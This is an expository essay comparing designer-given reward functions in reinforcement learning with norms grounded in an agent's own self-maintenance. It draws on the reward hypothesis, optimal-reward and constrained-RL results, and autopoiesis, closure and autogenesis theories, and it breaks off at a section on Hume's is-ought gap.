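# Internal norms and designer-given rewards in artificial learning agents

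## Where an agent's standards of good and bad can come from

A machine that learns from its own experience needs some standard by which things can go well or badly for it. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, that standard is usually a reward function, a rule that gives the system a number at each step. The system learns to increase the total over time. An engineer writes the rule, or trains another model to supply the numbers, and the learner takes it as given. Living things seem to work differently, since sugar is good for a bacterium even if nobody has specified that it is. Researchers in a tradition that runs from cybernetics and theoretical biology to present-day robotics argue that artificial agents could also have standards that follow from what they need to continue existing. Other researchers think a well-chosen reward is enough, or that machines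 with a stake in their own survival could be dangerous.

A norm is any standard that makes a state or an action count as good or bad, or as a success or a failure.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the usual formal account in a chapter of their 2018 textbook, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent, the part that learns and decides, interacts with an environment, which is everything else. At each time step $t$ the agent receives a description of the current situation, the state $S_t$, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, always a single number, and finds itself in a new state $S_{t+1}$. Its policy is the mapping from each state to the probabilities of the available actions. Learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, which in most applications is a discounted sum of future rewards:

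$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. It distinguishes two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go home to recharge. It receives a reward of +1 for each can. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, and then someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, which receives a reward of −3.

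The rescue penalty can change which action is best for the robot. Suppose that a step of searching brings in one can on average unless the battery dies, and that waiting brings in almost none. Suppose also that searching takes a high battery to low 30% of the time and drains a low one 40% of the time, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. For a robot with a low battery, the policy "search when high, recharge when low" is worth about 7.1. Searching once more before returning to that policy is worth about 6.1, so the robot does better to recharge. If the rescue penalty is zero, the extra search is worth about 7.3, so the robot does better to search and risk a flat battery, since a rescue also recharges it. The battery is the same in both cases, so a flat battery was bad for this agent, in the only sense that affects its learning, because a designer had assigned it a reward of −3.

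### Derived norms and norms of one's own

In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, the artificial life researchers Xabier Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert (2013) observe that a bacterium can fail to swim up a sugar gradient, but that it makes little sense to call a planet's departure from its orbit a failure. They then consider robots and coffee machines, which we do judge by norms, though the norms are derived. We can't tell whether a coffee machine is broken from facts about the machine alone, because the answer depends on its specifications and on what its users want from it. A machine that only gets lukewarm is broken for someone who wants coffee but works properly for someone who wants to warm milk.

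A designer-given norm is one that an artificial agent's builder or trainer sets. An internally grounded norm follows from what the agent needs to continue existing or working.

Biologists and philosophers have two main accounts of how norms can arise without a designer. On the evolutionary account, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a trait works properly when it does what natural selection favoured it for, so the norm comes from the history of the population. On the organisational account, a trait has a function because of what it now contributes to keeping the organism going. The two accounts can lead to different judgements about the same animal. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, gives the example of a goat born with two legs that still manages to live. The goat is defective compared with its ancestors,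 but if the norm is viability, it is on a par with any other goat.

The disagreement also applies to machines. A standard produced by artificial selection resembles the evolutionary kind, while the organisational account requires a machine whose current operation depends on what it does, which is harder to build.

### Autopoiesis and closure

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, in the early 1970s. It refers to the organisation of a system that continually produces its own parts and boundary. The standard example is a living cell, whose metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, while the membrane holds together the chemistry on which metabolism depends. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but relies on outsiders for its walls and machines. In *Genealogies of organizational closure* (2026), Rubin,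 Roli and colleagues trace the idea to Maturana's experiments on vision. These led him to see the nervous system as a closed loop of acting and perceiving, and then to set the nervous system aside and ask what makes a single cell autonomous.

Closure is the mutual dependence that holds such a system together, in which each process or constraint helps to sustain the others. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* (2022) sets out Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio's version step by step. It begins with constraints, which modify a process without themselves changing while the process runs. An enzyme, for example, constrains the reaction it speeds up. If a constraint X acts on a process that produces Y, and Y is itself a constraint on some other process, then Y depends on X. A set of constraints has closure when each member depends on another member and also helps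 to produce another. Cuciniello's example is the heart, which needs the oxygen that the lungs take in, while the lungs need the heart to keep beating. The same thing can be a constraint on one timescale and a product on another. An amoeba's outer membrane is a stable barrier for the molecules crossing it, but the cell continually rebuilds it over longer periods.

*The Triadic Principle of Biology* (2026) distinguishes closure from feedback, which people often confuse. Two things that influence each other form a feedback loop. They have closure only if they also jointly produce and maintain the constraints that let them operate. A thermostat and the temperature of a room form a feedback loop but lack closure, because the room's temperature does not help produce the thermostat.

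Even the stronger notion has trouble with borderline cases. *A Tale of Two Principles* (2026) reports the criticism that Varela's formulation, and a related one by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, are too abstract to clearly distinguish a cell from a candle flame. Deriving norms from closure also takes a further argument. Cuciniello defends the organisational account of purpose in its simplest form but declines to defend its account of normativity, calling it still contentious.

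### Two questions to ask of any learning system

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) bring to machine learning ideas from the enactive tradition in cognitive science, which treats perception as something an organism does through skilled engagement with its surroundings. They ask whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour, and whether the criteria of success and failure come from the agent or are imposed by someone else.

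In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that people have labelled. It cannot tell whether an output is right until it receives a label, and the labels also define what right means. A control system, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, continuously measures how far it is from its target and corrects itself, so it has a graded measure of its own success, although someone else chose the target. A reinforcement learning agent can also judge an action by what it led to much later, but its criteria still come from a reward function that it did not make.

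A reinforcement learner can evaluate itself in a real sense, although its criteria come from a reward that arrives from outside. In one class of methods that Barto (2012) describes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, a component of the agent learns to forecast the return, and a rise in the forecast reinforces an action before any actual reward comes in.

Rafiee and Sutton classify language models as supervised learning systems that imitate patterns in human text and cannot assess their own output without an external signal. This description is now incomplete, because developers commonly add a phase of reinforcement learning. *DéjàQ* (2026) formalises this phase by treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. The model receives a reward of 1 if an automatic check accepts its answer, for example because a program passes its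 tests, and 0 otherwise, with a deduction for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such training the dominant approach for reasoning models after their initial training. Where no easy check exists, another model can supply the reward. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains on predicted experimental gains and occasionally runs real experiments to keep the predictions accurate. On the first question, these language models therefore now belong with other reinforcement learners, but on the second they stay where Rafiee and Sutton put them, because developers choose the checks.

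These two questions are close to a distinction that Barandiaran and Egbert take from the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, between following a norm and establishing one. An autopilot follows a norm very well without establishing one. It is less clear what a machine would need in order to establish a norm, and Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether an artificial agent's self-maintenance would concern its battery, its hardware or its learned competence.

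### Five sources of norms

Many systems fall between a reward designed by an engineer and the self-production of a cell. Placing them requires distinguishing a reward computed inside the agent from a norm grounded in the agent, although the two sound alike.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out that an animal's reward signals always arise within the animal, for example in its dopamine system, and conclude that sorting rewards into internal and external is not useful. The textbook treatment also gives physical location little weight. It allows that the circuits computing a reward may sit inside the robot's body, but counts them as part of the environment because the learning component must not be able to alter them at will. Where a reward is computed therefore reveals little about whether it tracks the agent's needs. A chip on board the can-collecting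 robot could count cans and issue the +1s, but the reward would have no more to do with the robot's needs than before. The −3 for a flat battery does track a need, but a designer can delete it without changing the need. Similarly, if a faulty receptor makes a bacterium swim away from sugar and starve, the fault changes the signal the bacterium follows without changing the standard by which it has failed.

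With that in mind, the sources of norms can be arranged by how much of the standard a designer writes down.

1. A task reward. The designer decides what the agent is to achieve and scores it directly: +1 for each can, or +1 for a win at chess and −1 for a loss.

2. An intrinsic reward written by a designer. In the wide sense common in machine learning, this is any reward computed from the agent's own states or experience, such as how badly it predicted what it has just seen, or how far its energy level has strayed from a preferred value. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2008), in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, argue for a narrower use. They would count a taste for surprising situations, whatever those situations are, but exclude the search for food, and they warn that intrinsic does not mean internal. A child who does homework to get a dream job later has an internal motive, but the homework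 is still a means to something else. Barto doubts that any clean line exists and prefers a continuum. On either usage the designer chooses the formula.

3. A reward found by search or evolution. Singh and colleagues placed a simulated agent in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. The search had thus produced a standard that nobody wrote, in the service of a fitness function that somebody did. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, have language models write the candidate rewards as programs. A reward survives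 if the policy trained on it scores higher on it than every other policy in the population and than random behaviour. The motive is practical: in an open-ended environment, one that keeps presenting new situations so that nobody can list the useful goals in advance, specifying the reward is itself the bottleneck. On ten card-handling tasks fixed beforehand, collections of policies evolved in this way outdid policies trained from scratch, with half as many training episodes on the new task. Here the designer writes the rule of selection in place of the goal.

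4. Survival with no written reward. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) describes agents whose present outputs affect their own later parameters, under a single environmental constraint. There is no external evaluation signal and no bonus for curiosity, yet the agents put increasing effort into gathering information. Whoever builds the environment still decides what surviving in it takes.

5. A self-producing organisation. Here the processes that break down when things go badly are the same ones that made the system something that could break down. Cells are the standard example, and some theorists argue that only systems of this kind have norms of their own. Rafiee and Sutton judge that no existing method in artificial intelligence achieves it, including those that replace external rewards with curiosity or with goals the agent discovers for itself.

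## The case for rewards set by a designer

No existing artificial agent produces and maintains itself as a cell does, so in practice somebody has to supply its standard of success. The case for supplying it as a reward starts from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. If the hypothesis is true, a designer with a clear idea of what an agent should pursue can always write it down as a reward.

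### What a reward can express

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because the world and the agent may both behave randomly, the ranking has to cover lotteries, which give each history some probability. A Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest step, can represent the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

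Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Someone equally happy with an apple and a banana satisfies the axiom, but someone who thinks that justice and mercy cannot be compared does not. Transitivity rules out cycles by requiring anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

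Suppose two gambles give you the same chance of chocolate, and otherwise the first gives you an apple and the second a banana. If you prefer an apple to a banana, independence requires you to prefer the first gamble, whatever the chance of chocolate, because that chance is the same in both. Continuity requires that if you rank the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to you as the banana. This rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad.

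A ranking that satisfies these four axioms already has a utility function $u$, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. One could then define the reward for each step as the utility it adds. The trouble is that working out this gain may require a memory of everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for that memory. It concerns what happens to a preference between two futures, A and B, when the same step $t$ comes before both. The preference may weaken, by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step, but it must not reverse. In terms of lotteries:

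$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

Here $t\cdot A$ is the future A with the step $t$ in front, and $\sim$ marks indifference. When $\gamma(t)$ is 1, all the weights are one half, so the agent faces a fair coin toss between the two futures. It then does not care which one the extra step delays, even if it much prefers one of them.

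Given all five axioms, the utility of a history breaks down step by step into rewards:

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Bowling and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward from the ranking, and a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) say that rewards are a language for expressing preferences, and that a reward of 7 means nothing until we know which ranking it helps to produce. They add that the theorem relies on background choices that others could make differently, such as judging a policy by what it eventually leads to.

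Some goals fall outside the theorem. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can capture certain tasks, and gave efficient methods for detecting them. For example, suppose an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and each room has the same two buttons. We want it to press a different button in each room, but don't mind which goes where. Two policies are good and two are bad. The good pair and the bad pair both include each button in each room exactly once, so their total values are equal, and no reward can put both good policies above both bad ones. If the state also includes the last button pressed, the designer can solve this by rewarding a change of button.

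The theorem applies equally to an agent's own preferences and to those of a designer, who may observe things the agent cannot. A reward could therefore express a goal that followed from the agent's need to stay alive under the same conditions as a goal that an engineer made up.

### Rewarding more than the designer wants

A reward can express a goal perfectly and still be a poor one to learn from. Singh, Lewis and Barto's optimal-reward framework deals with this by separating the designer's measure of success from the agent's reward. The designer's measure, or fitness function $F$, scores a whole lifetime. The reward $r$ is whatever the agent learns from along the way. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best reward as

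$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

To evaluate a candidate reward $r$, the designer samples an environment $E$, lets the agent $A$ learn from $r$ there for a lifetime, and scores the resulting history $h$. The best reward is the one with the highest average score. Fitness is always one of the candidates, so the best reward can't do worse than fitness on average, at least in the kinds of environment the search covered.

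The hungry-thirsty grid world, where fitness depends only on food but a thirsty agent cannot eat, shows how the two can come apart. A meal relieves hunger for a single step, and after a drink thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step, so to do well the agent must keep walking back and forth between the food and the water. In the simulations of Singh and colleagues, each agent lived for 75,000 steps, and the best of the 3,240 candidate rewards was this one:

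| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, a thirsty agent receives 0.04 less reward per step than one that has recently drunk, so drinking raises its reward immediately. Without that difference, the agent would gain nothing from drinking until it had crossed the grid and eaten, and it would have to learn the connection by passing credit for the meal back through every step of the walk.

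Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than ignoring thirst. Some rewards kept agents from being thirsty for much more of their lives, but made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agents ate too little. Even among rewards that ignored thirst, a reward of zero for being hungry did far worse than a small negative one. The two express the same goal, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. Singh and colleagues suggest that the negative reward helps because it makes untried actions look promising by comparison, so the agent explores more.

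These advantages depend on the learner's limits. With a long enough life, a stable world and a learning method certain to find the best policy, rewarding fitness alone would be sufficient. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by varying how far ahead a simulated bird could plan. The bird lived in a small grid with a worm at the end of one of three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor. One reward counted only worms eaten, which was the designer's measure of success, and the others added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place. With no planning, the bird moved randomly and the reward made no difference. With eight steps of planning, it could always foresee a route to the worm, and the plain reward for worms was already the best possible. In between, the bonus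 helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

The gap was much larger when the bird could see a worm only by standing on it. Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating averaged about one worm, compared with 61 for birds that moved at random and 409 for those with the best combined reward. The birds rewarded only for eating got stuck because their model of the world predicted food where they had found it before.

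So a designer may have good reason to reward drinking or exploring without wanting either for its own sake or assuming that the standard comes from the agent's needs. The penalty for thirst is worth including only because it raises a score that somebody chose. The framework requires a way to score whole lifetimes and a representative sample of worlds for testing, which are hard to provide when the environment is open-ended.

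### Whether a trained agent has goals of its own

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin disputes the objection that the goals still belong to the designer. He starts from the evolutionary account of norms. Learning from feedback, like natural selection, preserves features because of their effects, so it too can create standards of success.

Butlin thinks that this gives the parts of a system functions, but that the system has a goal only if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to later. He compares two neural networks, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet labels images. In training it receives the correct label after each attempt, and its answer has no effect on which image comes next. DQN learned to play Atari games from the score. It can learn to choose a move that earns nothing now because the move leads to a position where points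 are available. We can therefore explain DQN's moves by how they tend to contribute to its total reward, and judge each move by the same standard. On Butlin's account, this is enough for DQN to be an agent with a goal, while AlexNet only has a function.

Whether a system has a goal depends on how it came to behave as it does. A network trained on labelled examples to copy DQN's every move would play identically without having DQN's goal. DQN keeps that goal even after engineers switch off its learning. Butlin denies that a language model trained only to predict the next word is an agent, because its outputs never affect its later inputs during training. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, which appears to meet his condition because each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward depends on the whole answer.

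This distinguishes DQN from the coffee machine, whose standard of success changes with what its user wants. If DQN's owner decides she would rather lose at Breakout, its moves will still have been selected for winning. But the content of its goal came from the score, and a different score would have produced a different goal. The account also doesn't require the agent to have anything at stake. DQN's standard would be the same whether or not losing affected its continued operation. Butlin sets aside theories of agency that are more specific to living things, and he does not claim that DQN has a goal in mind as a person might. He gives good grounds for saying that a trained agent has a goal, but the goal is still a designer-given norm.

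### Does survival have a complete ranking?

Mani Hamidi, a computer scientist, and Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist, accept the theorem but doubt that living things satisfy its axioms. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2026), they also argue more generally that every given reward gets its authority from something prior to it. They concede that having many needs is not in itself a problem. A formula can combine several drives into one number, and if their relative importance changes with circumstances, the designer can include the circumstances in the state.

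Their objection to completeness begins with the claim that an organism's ultimate goal is to persist long enough to reproduce. New ways of doing this keep evolving, and evolution provides no ranking of them. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, and there is no fact about which does it better. If the two are incomparable, completeness fails and no reward can represent the goal.

I think this objection is weaker than it looks, because the axiom is about one agent's ranking of the histories open to it. A grasshopper never has to choose between living as a grasshopper and living as grass. For a single agent, survival works like a pass mark and gives a complete ranking, in which all histories where the agent survives tie with each other and rank above all those where it dies. A simple reward that represents this goal is −1 on the step at which the agent dies and 0 on every other step. With no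 discounting, the agent's expected total over any period is minus its probability of dying in that period, so maximising the total maximises its chance of survival.

The objection is stronger for an evolving population, or for an open-ended learner that might turn into many different kinds of system. There may be no answer to the question of which kind it should become. Decision theorists have developed versions of utility theory that don't assume completeness, but the equivalence between goals and rewards that Bowling and colleagues proved doesn't hold in them.

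### Can a reward respect a limit on risk?

The objection to independence is harder to answer. Body temperature and blood acidity have lethal limits, so Hamidi and Deacon think that an animal treats them as requirements to satisfy and not as quantities to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a budget. Suppose that it wants as much food as possible at a risk of no more than 10%, and has these choices:

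| Choice | Expected food | Risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | No |
| B | 1 | 0% | Yes |
| Fair coin between A and B | 5.5 | 10% | Yes |

The animal prefers B to A because A is over the risk limit. Mixing each option half and half with B leaves B unchanged but turns A into the fair coin, which yields 5.5 food at an acceptable risk and so beats B. This violates independence, because mixing the same thing into both options has reversed the preference. The animal's preferences also violate continuity. The coin is better than B and B is better than A, so some gamble between the coin and A should be exactly as good as B. But adding even a tiny chance of A to the coin takes the risk over 10%, which makes the gamble worse than B.

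No agent that maximises expected reward can have these preferences. The coin's expected reward is always halfway between the expected rewards of A and B. If the coin is worth more than B, then A must be worth more than the coin, and the agent will choose A. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure, so both sides agree on the mathematics.

They can still disagree about how often goals take this form. The violation of independence comes from the cap on the probability of harm, since a lethal limit alone is compatible with independence, as the −1 for dying shows. Hamidi and Deacon illustrate such a cap but don't show that animals have one. Oddly, if the coin comes up A, the animal faces a 20% risk and would refuse to go if it applied the cap again then. A defender of rewards could take this as a sign that the goal is badly formed. But a designer with a thousand robots might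 sensibly limit the average risk across all of them, and send half to A and half to B.

The usual reply is to replace the limit with a penalty, so that the reward is the food minus $\lambda$ for each percentage point of risk. Then A is worth $10-20\lambda$, B is worth 1, and the coin is worth $5.5-10\lambda$. The agent chooses A if $\lambda$ is below 0.45 and B if it is above. At exactly 0.45 all three are worth 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the coin to A, even though A breaks the limit. Szepesvári (2020) explains the general case in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. When the best policy within the limits involves randomising, the right penalty makes it one of the top-scoring policies but leaves it tied with others that don't solve the original problem.

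A penalty recovers the rate at which the agent should trade food for risk. It can also recover the whole solution if a single option at the limit is good enough. If a third place offered 6 food at 10% risk, any $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.5 would make it the agent's only best choice. If it offered 5 food, which is less than the coin yields at the same risk, no penalty would make it the only best choice.

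The other reply is to enlarge the state, as in the example of the two rooms. Bowling and colleagues do this for some goals that involve steadiness. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1, and the designer mainly wants a predictable total. The agent should choose the opposite of the number it received, which it can do only if the state includes that number. With that number in the state, an ordinary reward can produce the right policy.

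Limits need a more elaborate version, in which the penalty becomes part of the state. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to act well under every value of the penalty, then adjust the penalty while the agent is running. The penalty rises after a period in which the agent misses a requirement and falls after one in which it does better than required. In the food example, suppose the penalty starts at 0 and rises or falls by 0.01 for each percentage point of risk over or under the limit. The agent chooses A five times, which raises the penalty to 0.5. It then chooses B, which lowers the penalty to 0.4, and alternates between A and B from then on. Over time it averages 5.5 food at 10% risk.

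Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this procedure satisfies the limits in the long run and comes close to the best achievable reward. Abel and Ho mention related methods that keep a running total in the state and suit goals such as holding a quantity within a range. The adjustable penalty recovers the right behaviour, but the original goal still can't be expressed as a single fixed reward. The rule that adjusts the penalty isn't part of what the agent maximises, and there may be no fixed penalty that would produce the right policy.

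The guarantee also applies to long-run averages, so it suits harms that an agent can survive, such as wear or minor damage. If the 20% risk in the example were a risk of death, an agent that began by choosing A five times would have about a one in three chance of surviving to choose B.

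## The case for norms that arise from the agent's own organisation

A designer can make survival a reward, and the agent will pursue it like any other goal. The organisational tradition starts instead from the fact that a living thing exists only as long as it keeps doing certain things, such as taking in food and rebuilding its parts. Its proponents argue that what the organism does can therefore succeed or fail by a standard that nobody assigned, and that things matter to the organism because its own existence depends on the outcome. Most people accept that organisms have to keep working to exist, but they disagree about whether a standard of success follows from this.

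### From metabolism to concern

In 1790, Immanuel Kant posed the problem that each part of an organism seems to exist for the sake of the others. According to Moss's 2024 review of essays on agency in nature, Kant thought nobody could study life without judging organisms to have purposes. But Kant regarded this as a limit of human understanding and did not claim to have discovered purposes in nature.

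The philosopher Hans Jonas made the stronger claim, starting from metabolism. Unlike a stone, which keeps the same matter, an organism lasts by replacing its matter, and it is dead once it is only a fixed collection of molecules. Jonas called the existence of organisms "their own achievement". An organism always needs more matter and may fail to get it, and Jonas thought this need gives even the simplest organism a point of view.

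He also argued that we know from our own experience what it is to want to go on living, so we can recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. This argument is less convincing, because people also see striving in machines that have nothing at stake.

Maturana and Varela reached a similar view through biology. Their definition of autopoiesis, or self-production, does not mention purpose. Maturana insisted that the molecules in a cell react only to their neighbours, not to the cell as a whole. According to Rubin and colleagues, Varela later saw the mechanistic side of the early theory as a limitation.

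In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) combined Jonas's philosophy with the theory of autopoiesis. They argued that a system that keeps producing itself is maintaining an identity, and that this already gives it a basic purpose. Events can help or hinder its self-production, so they acquire a value for it, as things to approach or avoid. Sucrose, for example, becomes food because a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to sustain itself. Weber and Varela therefore distinguish an organism's environment, the physical influences that reach it, from its world, the environment as the organism evaluates it.

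They make this argument in detail only for single cells. A multicellular body does not construct itself the way a cell does, and they say animals inherit their autonomy through the organisation of the nervous system. Applying the argument to animals, let alone robots, therefore takes further work.

### Being worse off while still alive

By the definition of autopoiesis, a system either still produces itself or has fallen apart. The definition therefore gives no basis for saying that a starving bacterium is worse off than a well-fed one, or that a bacterium has failed in a way it can recover from.

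In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed adding a further property, adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect, at least when it is close to the limits of what it can survive, whether it is moving towards or away from them, and it acts to change course if it is moving towards them. A bacterium that drifts into sugar by luck survives without regulating anything, whereas one that searches for sugar when its energy falls is adaptive. Its search can go well or badly long before it dies.

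Adaptivity then became part of a general definition of agency. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, thought that researchers had relied for too long on a loose or metaphorical idea of an agent. They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system's own activity distinguishes it from its surroundings.
- Asymmetry: the system is itself a source of its interaction with those surroundings. Running home from a storm meets this condition, but moving because the wind pushes you does not.
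- Normativity: the system regulates the interaction by norms that come from what it needs to stay viable.

The definition does not require an agent to be alive, so it allows artificial agents. The can-collecting robot moves under its own power, which meets the condition of asymmetry, but its activity does not make it an individual, and a designer sets the penalty for a flat battery. Barandiaran and Egbert later built a simulated protocell to define the condition of normativity exactly.

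Moss warns that tying agency to autonomy in this way risks being circular. If researchers define agency as whatever sets organisms apart, they discover nothing when they conclude that other systems lack it. Butlin, by contrast, counts the game-playing network DQN as an agent because of how it learned, although it does nothing to maintain itself. A definition can't settle whether how a system learns matters more than whether it maintains itself.

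### What has to depend on what

Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, agree with earlier critics that autopoietic theory is too abstract and explains less than it sets out to. Mossio, the philosopher Alvaro Moreno and their colleagues offer closure of constraints as a more exact account. On this account, as Corti (2023) explains in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the closed organisation that produces it. For example, a cell's ribosomes build an enzyme by following messenger RNA, and the enzyme ought to speed up its reaction because otherwise the organisation would cease to exist.

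The requirement that a system depend on constraints it produces excludes many natural cycles. Water evaporates, falls as rain and returns to the sea in rivers, which carve their own beds. But the water cycle would continue even if rivers did not shape their beds, so it does not meet the requirement. A cell meets it because it depends on constraints that it produces, although it too takes in matter and energy from outside.

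*Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) discusses a harder case, comparing a bacterium with the control centre that balances supply and demand on Britain's electricity network. The centre keeps the network at 400 kilovolts and runs on electricity itself. If it failed, its backup power would eventually run out and it would stop working. The centre therefore has to succeed to keep working, but not to keep existing. Its transistors and copper wires stay intact without power, and it can carry on as before when the power returns. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane, by contrast, break down without the metabolism that they make possible.

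Nave argues that only a system like the bacterium can have its own existence as a goal. The broader notion of operational closure, in which processes depend on one another, leaves out this connection between a system's activity and its physical structure. By this test, the can-collecting robot resembles the control centre, since recharging it undoes the damage of a flat battery. The contrast with living things isn't absolute, because a frozen embryo can also stop and start again. But metabolism built the embryo's parts, and the embryo has to keep rebuilding them once it thaws.

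### A history of selection or a present need

Millikan's evolutionary account traces the heart's function to natural selection. Barandiaran and Egbert argue that the function came before the selection, because selection favoured hearts for something they were already doing that organisms needed.

The organisational and evolutionary accounts disagree about things that have no history of selection. Suppose a mutation gives a bacterium a new enzyme that lets it digest a local sugar, and the bacterium would starve without it. On the organisational account, the enzyme has a function at once, whereas on the evolutionary account it has none until selection has acted on it. The accounts would also disagree about the parts of a cell if chemists one day assembled one from scratch.

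The evolutionary account explains malfunction better. A heart that cannot pump is still supposed to pump, because of what ancestral hearts did. This is harder to say if a part's function comes from what it now contributes. Reproduction is also difficult for the organisational account, since a Pacific salmon dies after spawning and so doesn't spawn to keep itself alive. Some defenders reply that parents and offspring belong to one organisation that extends across generations. This may explain why salmon spawn, but it moves the standard away from the individual's own survival, where Jonas had found it.

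### Where do set points come from?

Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution can't be the original source of norms. They ask where an agent's reward comes from. In standard reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies it. In theories based on homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal conditions, the reward comes from set points, such as a preferred temperature, and evolution is supposed to explain the set points. But natural selection requires things that already survive and reproduce, so it presupposes the self-maintenance it is meant to explain.

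They conclude that the chain must end in a physical system that maintains itself without having evolved to do so. Many ordered structures appear when energy flows through matter, but most hasten their own end, as a candle flame does by burning the wax that keeps it alight.

Their proposed stopping point is autogenesis, Deacon's theory of two processes that keep each other going, though each would exhaust itself alone. In the first, a group of catalysts speed up one another's production, but on their own they use up their raw materials and drift apart. In the second, molecules assemble into a closed shell, like that of a virus, until no loose molecules are left.

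Now suppose that the catalysts' reactions also produce the molecules that form shells. Shells will form most readily where the catalysts are concentrated, and will tend to enclose them. A shell keeps the catalysts together and stops the reaction from running away. If it breaks, the catalysts come into contact with fresh raw materials and the reaction starts again, producing the molecules for a new shell. Sometimes the pieces may form two shells with catalysts inside, so the same process that repairs the structure can also reproduce it.

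The molecules change, but the relation between the two processes persists. Hamidi and Deacon take this relation to be a minimal self, which can succeed or fail at persisting. They think it also explains heredity, because the system can pass on the relation before it has any genes. Molecules such as DNA could later serve this function.

They concede that they have not shown how such a process could start Darwinian evolution in a brain, which they would need to show to connect the theory with learning during a lifetime. They offer only a template, which still lacks biological candidates. They also say that their minimal notion of agency is necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency, because it leaves out the origins of multicellular bodies and nervous systems. Rubin and colleagues report that the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee has a more basic doubt about whether the autogen,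 the hypothetical system just described, is a plausible model of living things at all.

The regress argument conflates how a standard came about with what makes it a standard now. Evolution explains why human body temperature stays near 37°C, but a temperature of 45°C would kill a person because of how human bodies work today, whatever their history. A defender of the organisational view could therefore base norms on how the living body works, without a theory of the origin of life. The regress does show that if anything was good or bad for the first organisms, natural selection can't have made it so.

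### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume observed that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. If a bacterium swims away from sugar and starves, we can describe everything that happened without saying that it made a mistake.

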